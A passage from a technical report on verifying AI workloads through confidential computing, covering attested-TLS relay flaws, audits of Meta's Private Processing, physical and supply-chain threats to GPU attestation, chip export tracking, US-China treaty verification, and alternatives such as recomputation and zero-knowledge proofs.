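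The IETF, the standards body behind TLS, had already set up a working group on attested connections. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for researchers to analyse the protocol formally while the group writes it. The vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026.

A successor to that draft still attests during the handshake, and Sardar and colleagues say it remains vulnerable to relay attacks. In *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, a participant also objected that the successor adds a message to TLS and extends how it derives keys, and that the charter forbids both. The rival proposal, IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2025), attests after the handshake and ties the result to the existing connection. Trail of Bits recommends the same approach in its advice to developers.

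If the machine attests after the connection is set up, an application can send data before the client has checked the machine. At a November 2025 meeting, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this, according to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a possible solution, a client-side gate that holds back outgoing data until attestation passes and discards it if attestation fails. The gate leaves TLS unchanged, but the machine attests while the handshake is still in progress, so auditors should wait for a formal analysis before relying on it.

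### Whether the hardware failed

The researchers broke a way of combining attestation with a connection, not the hardware root of trust. Van Lare (2026) makes this point in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replying to some news coverage that presented the finding as a failure of confidential computing as a whole. The studies assume that Intel's and AMD's hardware works as intended, and the attestations in a relay attack are genuine. Sardar also accepts that users of confidential computing have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

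The distinction matters for repairs because vendors can replace a protocol on existing machines, but that is less reassuring to an auditor who has already sent questions to the wrong machine.

Van Lare's company, Anjuna, sells an alternative. Anjuna's method verifies each TEE, gives it a shared secret only if it passes, and uses that secret to set up the connection. An impostor that never passed the check would not have the secret. But the method needs a safe way to deliver the secret to the machine that attested. It also fails if an attacker later extracts the secret from any machine that holds it, so it still depends on keeping keys inside the TEE.

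The evidence Sardar and colleagues give does not fully support their claim that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They base the claim on its CVE, which has a higher severity score than many hardware attacks, including one on AMD processors that scored 5.3. But their comparison also includes WireTap and TEE.fail, which have no score because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The lack of a score does not indicate how much damage these attacks could do.

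### Audits of Meta's service

Two outside firms examined Private Processing in 2025. Trail of Bits found 28 issues before the launch, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons in Trail of Bits' report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025).

In the first half of the year, NCC Group specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI spent 115 person-days reviewing the part of the service that summarises messages. That is more than five months of work for one person. An auditor who checked several developers could not repeat a review of that length for every update.

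The audits are good evidence that outside review makes these services safer, because Trail of Bits found serious faults that valid attestations would not have revealed. They are weaker evidence about the service today, since both describe software from 2025. Trail of Bits also did not find the relay problem. According to Sardar, a member of its team confirmed that the review did not use formal methods. Trail of Bits thinks Meta could have caught many of the faults earlier by testing how the system responded when a component misbehaved or received malicious input, and it expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

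Good figures on how many organisations use confidential computing are hard to find, so it is unclear how many have been exposed to such faults. Counting the customers who rent confidential virtual machines would not measure this exposure, because customers can rent them without ever checking the attestation. A survey would be more useful if it covered who verifies the attestation, which versions they refuse and what happens when a check fails.

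### Which problems time should mend

| Problem | Cause | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No GPU profiling or event timing | Deliberate protection against leaks | Will probably remain, with better substitutes |
| GPUs left in a stale state | Technical fault | NVIDIA could repair it |
| Missing patches in vLLM and SGLang | Software not yet adapted | Should reach ordinary releases |
| Software that others can't reproduce | Difficult engineering | Achievable, but needs checking at every release |
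| Outdated reference values and minimum versions | Constant updates | Permanent work for the verifier |
| Attested TLS open to relay attacks | Protocol design | Needs a new standard and changes to existing products |

NVIDIA could ease the first problem without giving up the protection, for example by letting the software inside a confidential virtual machine collect detailed timings and encrypt them for the workload's owner. The operator would not see the timings directly, but might still learn something from how the measurements changed the machine's behaviour. In an audit, the developer is also the operator, so the auditor would have to decide whether faster debugging was worth that risk.

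## Who could falsify the evidence: machine owners, chip makers and governments

Suppose the developer in the audit example owns its data centre. The auditor visits for a few days a year, and the developer's engineers have the machines to themselves the rest of the time, perhaps for five years. They can open a server, attach equipment to its memory, and try again if the first attempt fails. The vendors' threat models largely exclude these physical attacks.

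The developer could falsify reports without attacking the machine that the auditor tests. It could buy another server of the same model, extract an attestation key in a private laboratory, and use that key to sign reports for an unprotected machine. Researchers extracted such keys with cheap equipment in 2025. To rule this out, the auditor needs a list of the specific devices in the data centre and should reject reports signed with any other device's key. The developer would then have to extract a key from a listed machine, where inspectors or cameras might catch it.

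### Guarding machines that the suspect owns

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) requires any check that relies on features inside AI chips to use hardware that is at least tamper-evident, meaning that the owner cannot disable or weaken it without leaving signs that an inspector could find. Tamper-proof hardware would also prevent the tampering.

Researchers disagree about how much protection to demand. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware that can withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including governments. Ansari argues for tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose nuclear inspectors combine accounts of declared material with site visits, remote surveillance and satellite images. Ansari's standard is easier to meet and suits a treaty, because a broken seal gives the other parties grounds to act. It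 protects secrets less well, because a developer who opened a machine to copy the auditor's questions would already have them by the time an inspector found the broken seal.

| Measure | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Count the machines, check their identities and look for damage | Ansari rates ordinary visits as deployable now, but cites auditing researchers who consider the most demanding kind, with short notice and destructive tests, not yet feasible |
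| Cameras | Record anyone who opens a server between visits | Nuclear inspectors already use remote surveillance, but someone would have to adapt it to AI data centres |
| Register of chips | Track each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term, according to Ansari |
| Tamper-resistant casings | Keep people out of the server, or show that they got in | Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of suitable casings as an open problem |
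| Casings that destroy keys | Erase the chip's secrets when someone opens the casing | Requires research, according to Ansari |

The best-known design for a casing that destroys keys is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It encloses the AI chip with a second processor that monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secrets and can blow tiny fuses that disable it permanently. Its designers are confident that some version would work, but expect strong physical security to take several years. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the chip.

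Such a casing would also complicate repairs. Technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts, so the auditor would need to attend each repair or have someone trustworthy install new keys afterwards. False alarms could be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so a false alarm that blew the fuses in an eight-GPU server would destroy $240,000 of hardware.

Inspections catch widespread tampering much more easily than a single altered machine. If inspectors open servers at random, then approximately:

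chance of missing all the altered servers = (1 − share of servers altered)^(number opened)

Suppose inspectors open 300 of 10,000 servers at random. If the developer has altered 100 servers, the inspectors have about a 5% chance of missing them all, but if it has altered only one, that chance is 97%. Random inspections therefore suit a rule on total computation, because a developer would have to falsify records from many machines to hide a violation. They work poorly for a safety test on one server that the developer chose in advance. The auditor could improve the odds by picking the server at random on the day of the test and accepting only a report signed with that server's keys.

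### What the chip maker could do

These measures restrict the developer but not NVIDIA, which determined the GPU's keys, circuits and firmware before anyone sealed the casing. NVIDIA could falsify the evidence in at least three ways.

A chip maker could certify an ordinary computer program as a real GPU. It could also build a hidden circuit into a chip, or sign firmware that copies a model's weights or reports false security settings, then publish a matching reference value so that the firmware passes verification. The auditor's list of devices would help against a fake GPU, but not against altered firmware or hidden circuits in a real one.

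Outsiders would struggle to detect any of this, because the signatures would be valid. The company could send altered firmware to one customer while researchers studied clean copies elsewhere. A designer could also make a backdoor respond only to a message signed with a secret key, so nobody without the key could trigger it in a test. The circuit needed to check that signature could be very small. Ansari describes a proposed off-switch for AI chips in which the signature-checking circuit takes about 40,000 transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, so a backdoor of that size would use one two-millionth of the chip's transistors.

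NVIDIA has strong reasons not to falsify the evidence. Banks, cloud companies and governments buy the same GPUs, and many would look for another supplier if they learned of a backdoor. The company could also face lawsuits and prosecution for fraud. A backdoor in every chip would require many engineers to keep quiet, and any of them might talk to a journalist or a regulator.

These restraints are weaker against a narrow fraud. Issuing a single false certificate might involve only the few people with access to a signing key, and it would leave no trace in other customers' chips. This kind of fraud would also be the most useful against one auditor. Even so, deliberate cheating in an ordinary audit seems unlikely, because NVIDIA would gain little by helping a customer, even a large one, pass a safety test, and would risk a great deal.

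### Dishonest, compromised and coerced makers

The same false attestation could come from a chip maker that wants to cheat, one that attackers have broken into, or one that a government has coerced. Each case calls for different precautions.

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is a clear precedent for a dishonest maker. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970, rigged the machines it sold to other governments, and read their messages for decades. The case is weak evidence that NVIDIA would rig its chips, since few companies have owners who value intelligence above sales. It is stronger evidence that rigged hardware is hard to detect, because some of the customers were governments with their own codebreakers.

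Reputation and law do not protect an honest maker from theft. In 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole files from NVIDIA that included two expired certificates for signing Windows software, and other people soon used them to sign malware. Those certificates had nothing to do with GPU attestation, and a company would normally guard the keys it uses to certify its devices more closely. If one of those keys were stolen, the main danger would be the period before the maker discovered the theft and revoked the key.

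A government could also order a chip maker to sign false evidence. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether it could compel the signature. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations, including manufacturers, to support state intelligence work. A maker under such an order might have to keep it secret, and its good reputation would make the false evidence more convincing.

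The risk of coercion depends on whose government is involved. A US regulator checking a US developer has little to fear from an order by its own government, unless that government wants the developer to pass. A foreign verifier has more reason to worry. In December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that President Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from the job, and that the vice-president had offered to have officials reassure NVIDIA's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Neither action amounts to coercion, but a foreign government could reasonably conclude that the company and the White House are close.

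American politicians have doubts too. The senators questioned Huang about chip smuggling and about his relationship with a former executive of an NVIDIA customer, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). These allegations do not concern device keys or firmware, so they are not evidence against NVIDIA's attestations. But the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An auditor who relies on NVIDIA's signature has to answer a similar question about how far to trust the company without oversight.

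### Foundries, packaging and shipping

NVIDIA designs its GPUs, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips. Other firms package them with memory and build them into servers, which shippers then deliver.

A foundry receives the full layout of a chip and could in principle add a circuit before production. This would be harder for a foundry than for NVIDIA, because the foundry would have to understand a design it did not write and make a change that passed NVIDIA's tests. A foundry could also make extra chips in secret. Without certificates, those chips could not pass attestation, but they could still train a model in a data centre that no inspector knew about. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made advanced chips, below 14 nanometres, in 2023, according to a study that Ansari cites, so a treaty body could realistically monitor them all.

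Later in the supply chain, a packaging firm handles the GPU and its memory together, and a probe hidden at that stage could read weights and prompts from the H100's unencrypted memory. A server builder could alter the circuit board, as could a thief while the machine is in transit. Attestation should reveal a counterfeit GPU or altered firmware, but not a probe that only reads data.

Each of these firms would face some of the same restraints as NVIDIA, but the auditor may not know their names. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards and dismantling random samples to look for alterations.

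### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator publicly raised the possibility of a backdoor in NVIDIA's H20 chip. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company and asked it to explain the risk and submit supporting documents. The H20 is a slower Hopper GPU that NVIDIA designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government had blocked its sale there in April and agreed in mid-July to allow it again.

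The regulator gave two reasons for its summons. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Both reasons help explain China's concern, but neither is evidence that the H20 contained such functions. The regulator published no technical findings with the summons.

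NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states would find and exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption that officials could unlock. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

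Chinese customers had no good way to check NVIDIA's denial, because the firmware is closed and a hidden circuit could be tiny. The denial also covered only remote access and control, which is less than an auditor would need, because whoever runs the certificate authority can certify a false GPU without a backdoor.

News organisations reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to pause production. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China. These steps do not show that Beijing believed the allegation, because it also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The trade dispute has since moved to more powerful products. According to *US Congress Moves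 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Washington still allowed case-by-case sales of the faster H200 to China in December 2026.

### Location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, the proposal that worried China's regulator, is now close to becoming US law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. It would require exported chips to have a way to show where they are.

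The most technical option is a "ping". A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the time taken for the reply limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

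The ping shows only where the key is, so someone who extracted the key could move the chip to another country and answer from a computer near the server. Location checks therefore depend on the same physical security as attestation, and the attacker has physical possession of the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), this version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several mechanisms, including pings, inspections and company "attestation", which here means a statement by the company, not a report signed by the hardware.

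On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirmed that the bill included the Chip Security Act and said Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

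Supporters can point to Huang's statement to the Senate that he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA's chips into China. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks could also make trade easier. If the US government could see where chips ended up, it would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers pass through.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review. Foster's word is the only evidence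 for the account, because the representatives put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

An existing NVIDIA product supports Foster's account. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A tool for willing customers is easier to build than one that resists smugglers, but the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible now looks weak, at least for basic location checks.

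Other objections are stronger. Rehman points out that the committee's version called for "periodic" inspections, which would give an owner time to move incriminating equipment if the dates were predictable. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is practical, and random visits would solve the problem. Location checks also miss remote use. Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were using the internet to access advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where the chips could pass every location check. The defence bill deals with this separately by requiring licences for remote access.

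Foreign buyers may also worry that location tracking will lead to remote shutdown. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips that turn up in export-controlled countries, and Ansari warns that many states would not accept a remote off-switch that gave one government so much leverage. A location check does not need an off-switch, but a buyer who cannot inspect the firmware cannot confirm that the chip lacks one. The law could therefore help the US government enforce its export controls while making China less willing to accept evidence from NVIDIA's chips in any future agreement.

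### Verification between the United States and China

A treaty between the two countries combines all these problems. The inspected country controls the data centres and can give its engineers state resources. It regards its models as strategic assets and may suspect the inspectors of spying. The chips come from a company in one of the two countries, so the other will always have reason to distrust the maker.

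In a US data centre with NVIDIA GPUs, a Chinese verifier would have to worry that the US government controlled the building and could also put pressure on the chip maker. An American verifier would have the same problem in a Chinese data centre with chips from Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. If the Chinese data centre used NVIDIA GPUs, the American verifier could trust the maker more, but Chinese engineers would still have physical access to the machines, and China might suspect that the chips were being used to spy on it.

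Baker and colleagues based their study on existing research and interviews with 18 experts. They list six obstacles to trusting the security features in AI chips. They regard the first two in the table as past or current failings and the other four as inherent in the hardware.

| Obstacle | Why it matters | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Researchers with small budgets have broken security features from leading companies | Pay outside experts to attack new designs before anyone relies on them |
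| Weak security practices | Makers seldom invite leading laboratories to test their chips | Outside testing, and separate modules used only for security |
| Speed against security | Customers reward faster chips and earlier releases | Put the checks in separate devices |
| Untrusted supply chains | The verifier may distrust the designer and the factory | Disclose designs and compare them with scans of finished chips |
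| Untrusted surroundings | The inspected country controls the building and its networks | Cameras and inspections against physical attack, and secure design against digital attack |
| Little scope for repair | A flaw in the circuits usually lasts as long as the chip | Correct the firmware where possible, or replace the chips |

Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD confidential computing and root-of-trust technology, but a high count may partly reflect more searching. They also write that NVIDIA's GPUs have only the broader-purpose GSP and no dedicated security module. This overlooks the H100's separate security processor, the FSP, although its firmware is closed.

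The proposed solutions are expensive or unfinished. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Checking a chip against its published design is still a research problem, and NVIDIA or Huawei would have to show its most valuable designs to a rival country. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing features may turn out to be secure enough, but a government would be unwise to sign a treaty on that assumption.

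They therefore propose separate devices that both countries have examined. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between AI chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. The verifier would re-run parts of the declared work to see whether the results matched. It would also compare the total power used with what the declared work should need, since a large gap would suggest hidden work.

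The re-runs would happen on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers in a room that both sides guard. The verifier would supply the machines and protect them from tampering. The inspected country would control everything that left the room, so the verifier could take away a result but not a model. Nuclear inspections use a similar compromise, in which the host country's representatives accompany the inspectors throughout.

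Using a trusted cluster does not completely remove the need to trust the chip maker. The most direct way to re-run work from an NVIDIA GPU is on another NVIDIA GPU, which a Chinese verifier may also distrust. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware would cost about 10,000 times as much, which rules it out except for tiny samples. The inspected country could instead convert its program to run on the verifier's own chips. If the results roughly matched those from the original chips, a backdoor in the original chips could not have changed the results much.

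Encryption also limits network taps, which are useful only if the traffic is readable or the inspected country shares the key. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs would therefore make taps harder to use. The best taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment close to the chips. Sensors are simpler but imprecise, so a country could hide a small amount of work within their margin of error. That margin will matter more as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

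Whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work need the least new technology, so they could start soonest. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. In the first years of an agreement, the two countries would probably have to rely more on people than on signatures from chips.

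### When trusting the maker is reasonable

The table covers only trust in the chip maker. Even if the maker is honest, the party being verified still has possession of the machine and could use that access to falsify the evidence.

| Verifier | Suspected party | Chip maker | Is it reasonable to trust the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank renting a cloud server | Cloud company's staff, or hackers | Intel or AMD, with NVIDIA | Yes, because the makers have little to gain from helping the suspect |
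| User of a cloud company's own chips | The cloud company itself | The same company | No, although the chips may still stop a rogue employee |
| Developer with its model in a customer's data centre | The customer | NVIDIA | Usually, but the customer has time to attack the machine |
| Independent auditor | Developer with its own data centre | NVIDIA | Usually, for an ordinary safety test with the machines under guard |
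| Independent auditor | Developer that designs its own chips, such as Google | The developer | No, because the suspect controls the root of trust |
| US regulator | US developer | NVIDIA | Mostly, because the maker is subject to US law |
| US export authorities | Foreign buyer or smuggler | NVIDIA | Partly, because the maker has a commercial interest in sales |
| American treaty inspectors | China | NVIDIA | More than a Chinese maker, but Chinese engineers hold the machines |
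| American treaty inspectors | China | Huawei | No, because China could compel the maker |
| Chinese treaty inspectors | United States | NVIDIA | No, because the United States could put pressure on the maker |

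## Ways to rely less on one manufacturer, and their price

A Chinese inspector in an American data centre cannot reasonably accept NVIDIA's signature alone, nor can someone auditing a company that designs its own chips rely only on that company's signature. Several methods could provide other evidence. Some make the manufacturer's signature harder to abuse, while others check the chip's work without using its security features. Every method also adds parties to the trusted computing base, so a verifier has to compare them with the parties it removes.

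### Attestations from more than one maker

The reports from Intel and NVIDIA on a single server cover different parts of the machine, so the auditor cannot use one to check the other. To benefit from a second maker, the auditor needs two makers to confirm the same fact. The developer could run the safety test on a server with an Intel processor and again on one with an AMD processor. The auditor would accept the score only if both attestations were valid and the scores agreed.

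Suppose, purely for illustration, that in any year there is a 5% chance that someone can forge Intel's reports and a 5% chance that someone can forge AMD's. If the flaws are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If some flaws affect both makers, the formula is:

chance that both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*²

Here *c* is the chance of a shared flaw, and *q* is the chance that one maker's own flaws are enough when there is no shared flaw. Each maker's total chance is 5% in every row below.

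| Chance of a shared flaw (*c*) | Chance from one maker's own flaws (*q*) | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 4.04% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 1.04% | 4.0% |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw makes joint failure nearly five times as likely. The last row is probably the most realistic for a developer who owns the machines, because the 2025 attacks on memory worked against both Intel and AMD. The two makers' different firmware should give more protection against a remote hacker.

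A second server also makes secrets less safe, because the weights sit on both servers and a thief has to break into only one. If each server has a 5% chance of being vulnerable and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 9.75%.

*Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) describes a larger version for online organisations that make decisions by members' votes. Five operators run the same program, possibly inside TEEs, and the organisation accepts a result if three agree. Operators lose a deposit if they submit a wrong answer. The arrangement still works if two operators fail, but all five could fail together if they use the same make of chip.

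An auditor could use processors from two manufacturers today. This requires a second server and a second run, which would add little cost for a test but would double the cost of a whole chat service. Both servers would still need NVIDIA GPUs, so this method reduces dependence on Intel or AMD but does little to reduce dependence on NVIDIA.

### Open designs and chip inspection

Open roots of trust address a different weakness, that outsiders cannot read the design of the part that measures the firmware and signs the report. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, publishes a complete design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, started jointly by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a smaller block that a manufacturer builds into its own processor or GPU.

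With either design, researchers can look for flaws before an attacker finds them, and several companies can make compatible parts. But the maker still produces the chip, loads its keys and certifies them, and researchers still can't inspect the closed circuits around an open root of trust inside a GPU. Baker and colleagues say that thoroughly vetted open designs still need to be developed and adopted in leading AI chips. An open root of trust should add little to running costs, but it doesn't help with GPUs already in service.

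A published design is also weak evidence about a particular chip, because the factory could have made something else. To check, inspectors would have to take finished chips apart, scan their layers and compare the layout with the design. This method is still at the research stage.

Scanning destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a maker had put a backdoor in half of its H100s, ten randomly chosen chips would include at least one altered chip 99.9% of the time. At $30,000 each, the ten would cost $300,000, plus the laboratory's work. If the maker had altered only 1% of its H100s, inspectors would need about 300 chips, costing $9 million, for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. They would almost certainly miss a single chip altered for one audit. Inspection therefore removes some of the need to trust the designer and the foundry, mainly against widespread tampering,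 but it requires trust in the laboratory and whoever selects the sample.

### Public logs of approved software

A public log of software fingerprints, such as those for Apple's and Meta's services, normally arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, with a single hash at the top that depends on every entry. To prove that one fingerprint is among a million, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, from which a phone can recompute the top one. If the operator later deletes or changes an entry, the top hash will no longer match the copies that outsiders have kept. The outsiders also have to compare their copies with each other, or the operator could show different logs to different people.

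Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that a log can keep old attestations as well as fingerprints, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day. Such a record could be useful in a recent case he describes, in which the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based private inference. This doesn't show that a TEE failed, since a secret can also leak before it reaches one or through a flaw in the approved software. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, so logs may soon matter to more people.

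A log of software versions makes it harder for an operator to secretly give one user an altered program. It barely slows the system. The main expense is paying skilled people to read each new version, since the log protects nobody if they don't. The log also adds its keepers and the reviewers to the trusted computing base, which still includes the chip maker. For example, someone with Apple's signing keys could certify a fake server that reported a fingerprint from the log.

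### Separate security devices

A separate device can collect evidence without relying on the GPU to report accurately. Baker and colleagues treat FlexHEG, the sealed casing with a second processor, as a kind of network tap.

The tap does not have to run the model, so it can be simpler than a GPU, and both sides of a treaty can examine it before installation. Baker and colleagues think some versions could fit existing AI chips. Because the tap has full access to code and data, it might also detect small violations that a power meter would miss.

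Some versions could also block prohibited work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes using FlexHEG and similar mechanisms to record training runs and limit how much computation unattested work can use. This would give whoever controls the device power over the owner's data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

With this method, the verifier no longer relies on NVIDIA alone for evidence, but must also trust the device's designers, its factory and the people who guard the casing. The verifier would gain less if the same foundry made both the GPU and the device.

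### Recomputing a sample of the work

A verifier that has trusted computers and access to the weights can repeat some of the work. The developer records a fingerprint of every request and reply. The verifier then picks some at random, reruns them on a trusted cluster that both sides guard, and compares the results. The developer has to record the replies before the verifier chooses, or it could correct the chosen ones.

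If the verifier recomputes a share *s* of all replies and the developer has falsified *k* of them, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

| Share recomputed | 10 false replies | 100 false replies | 1,000 false replies | False replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | About 29 |

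Recomputing a 1% sample of answers would almost certainly expose a company that regularly swapped in a cheaper model, but it would miss a single falsified answer 99 times out of 100. The auditor should therefore recompute every answer in a safety test that is short enough to make this practical.

The extra computation is roughly the share recomputed, so a 1% sample needs about 1% more, less than the overhead of confidential mode on most standard software. Checking can also be faster than the original work, because a model writes a reply one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the reply can feed all of it through the model at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives timings for Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on one RTX Pro 6000. Reading about 4,096 tokens took 1.3 seconds, while writing took 37.4 milliseconds per token, or about 153 seconds for the same number.

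Results are hard to compare because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds them, and the rounding depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. A rerun can therefore produce a different word even when no one has cheated. One remedy is to accept small differences, as a method called TOPLOC does when it compares features of the intermediate results, but a cheat might hide within the tolerance. Another is to record every setting that affects rounding, which lets software on an ordinary processor reproduce the exact outputs of NVIDIA's L40, A100 and H100 GPUs. A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA can then do the rerun without an NVIDIA chip, but imitating a GPU is far too slow for anything except tiny samples.

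*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) describes a way to check a sample of the computation behind a single reply. The provider commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals a few, chosen at random, so that the client can check the arithmetic connecting them without needing the full weights. With Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, each reveal took 0.007 milliseconds and the client's check took 12.44 milliseconds. A small change to the computation could still escape detection, so the method suits services that handle many requests, where a provider that keeps cheating would face many checks.

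For training, the developer would save the model at regular intervals, and the verifier would rerun randomly chosen segments between consecutive saves. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, 30 reruns would have about a 96% chance of catching it. In a run of 1,000 segments, that is 3% of the computation. But if the original run took 90 days and the trusted cluster were a hundredth the size of the developer's, the reruns would take 270 days. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting training code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial rerun.

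Recomputation, which reruns declared work on a separate cluster, can check that work without relying on the developer's chips or their maker. However, the verifier has to trust the cluster's hardware and guards, and the developer has to trust them with its weights.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Power meters and network sensors can help find work that a developer never declared, but interpreting a power reading requires a good estimate of how much power the declared work needs. Baker and colleagues want better models of how efficiently a cluster can run a given job, because a developer could declare an inefficient program and use the spare capacity for something else.

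Even a good estimate of power use can leave many GPUs undetected. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. A 5% margin of error is 350 kilowatts, enough to run 500 GPUs. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, the same margin is enough to run 5,000, which counts as large-scale computing under Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of advanced chips.

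Traffic in and out of the building gives different evidence. Two sites training a 41-billion-parameter model together in the ordinary way would exchange about 82 gigabytes of gradients at every step, at two bytes per parameter. Over a connection limited to one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take about 82 seconds, compared with the 16 seconds that a protected training step took on one server in Asad and Grunseid's tests. A low limit on outside traffic would make ordinary joint training very slow. Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often, so the limit would give weaker evidence about a team that had planned for it.

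These measurements depend on whoever builds, installs and calibrates the sensors, and on the estimates of normal use, but not on the GPU maker. Meters cost little compared with the GPUs, but the analysis is immature. Ansari rates power monitoring of individual AI requests as speculative and found no vendor that offered it. Monitoring a whole building is easier because data centres already measure their power use.

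### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights or relying on any chip's security features. The provider first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so each input has exactly one correct result. The provider then publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them.

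For each request, the provider writes the model's calculations as equations between polynomials, such as *x*² + 3*x*. The verifier tests these equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so:

chance that a false equation passes one test ≤ *d* ÷ number of possible points

There are so many possible points that a few tests are enough. In practice, a hash of the proof so far determines the points, so the verifier doesn't need to be online. Solberg gives the error of his proof system as 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹. Random masks added to the proof hide the weights.

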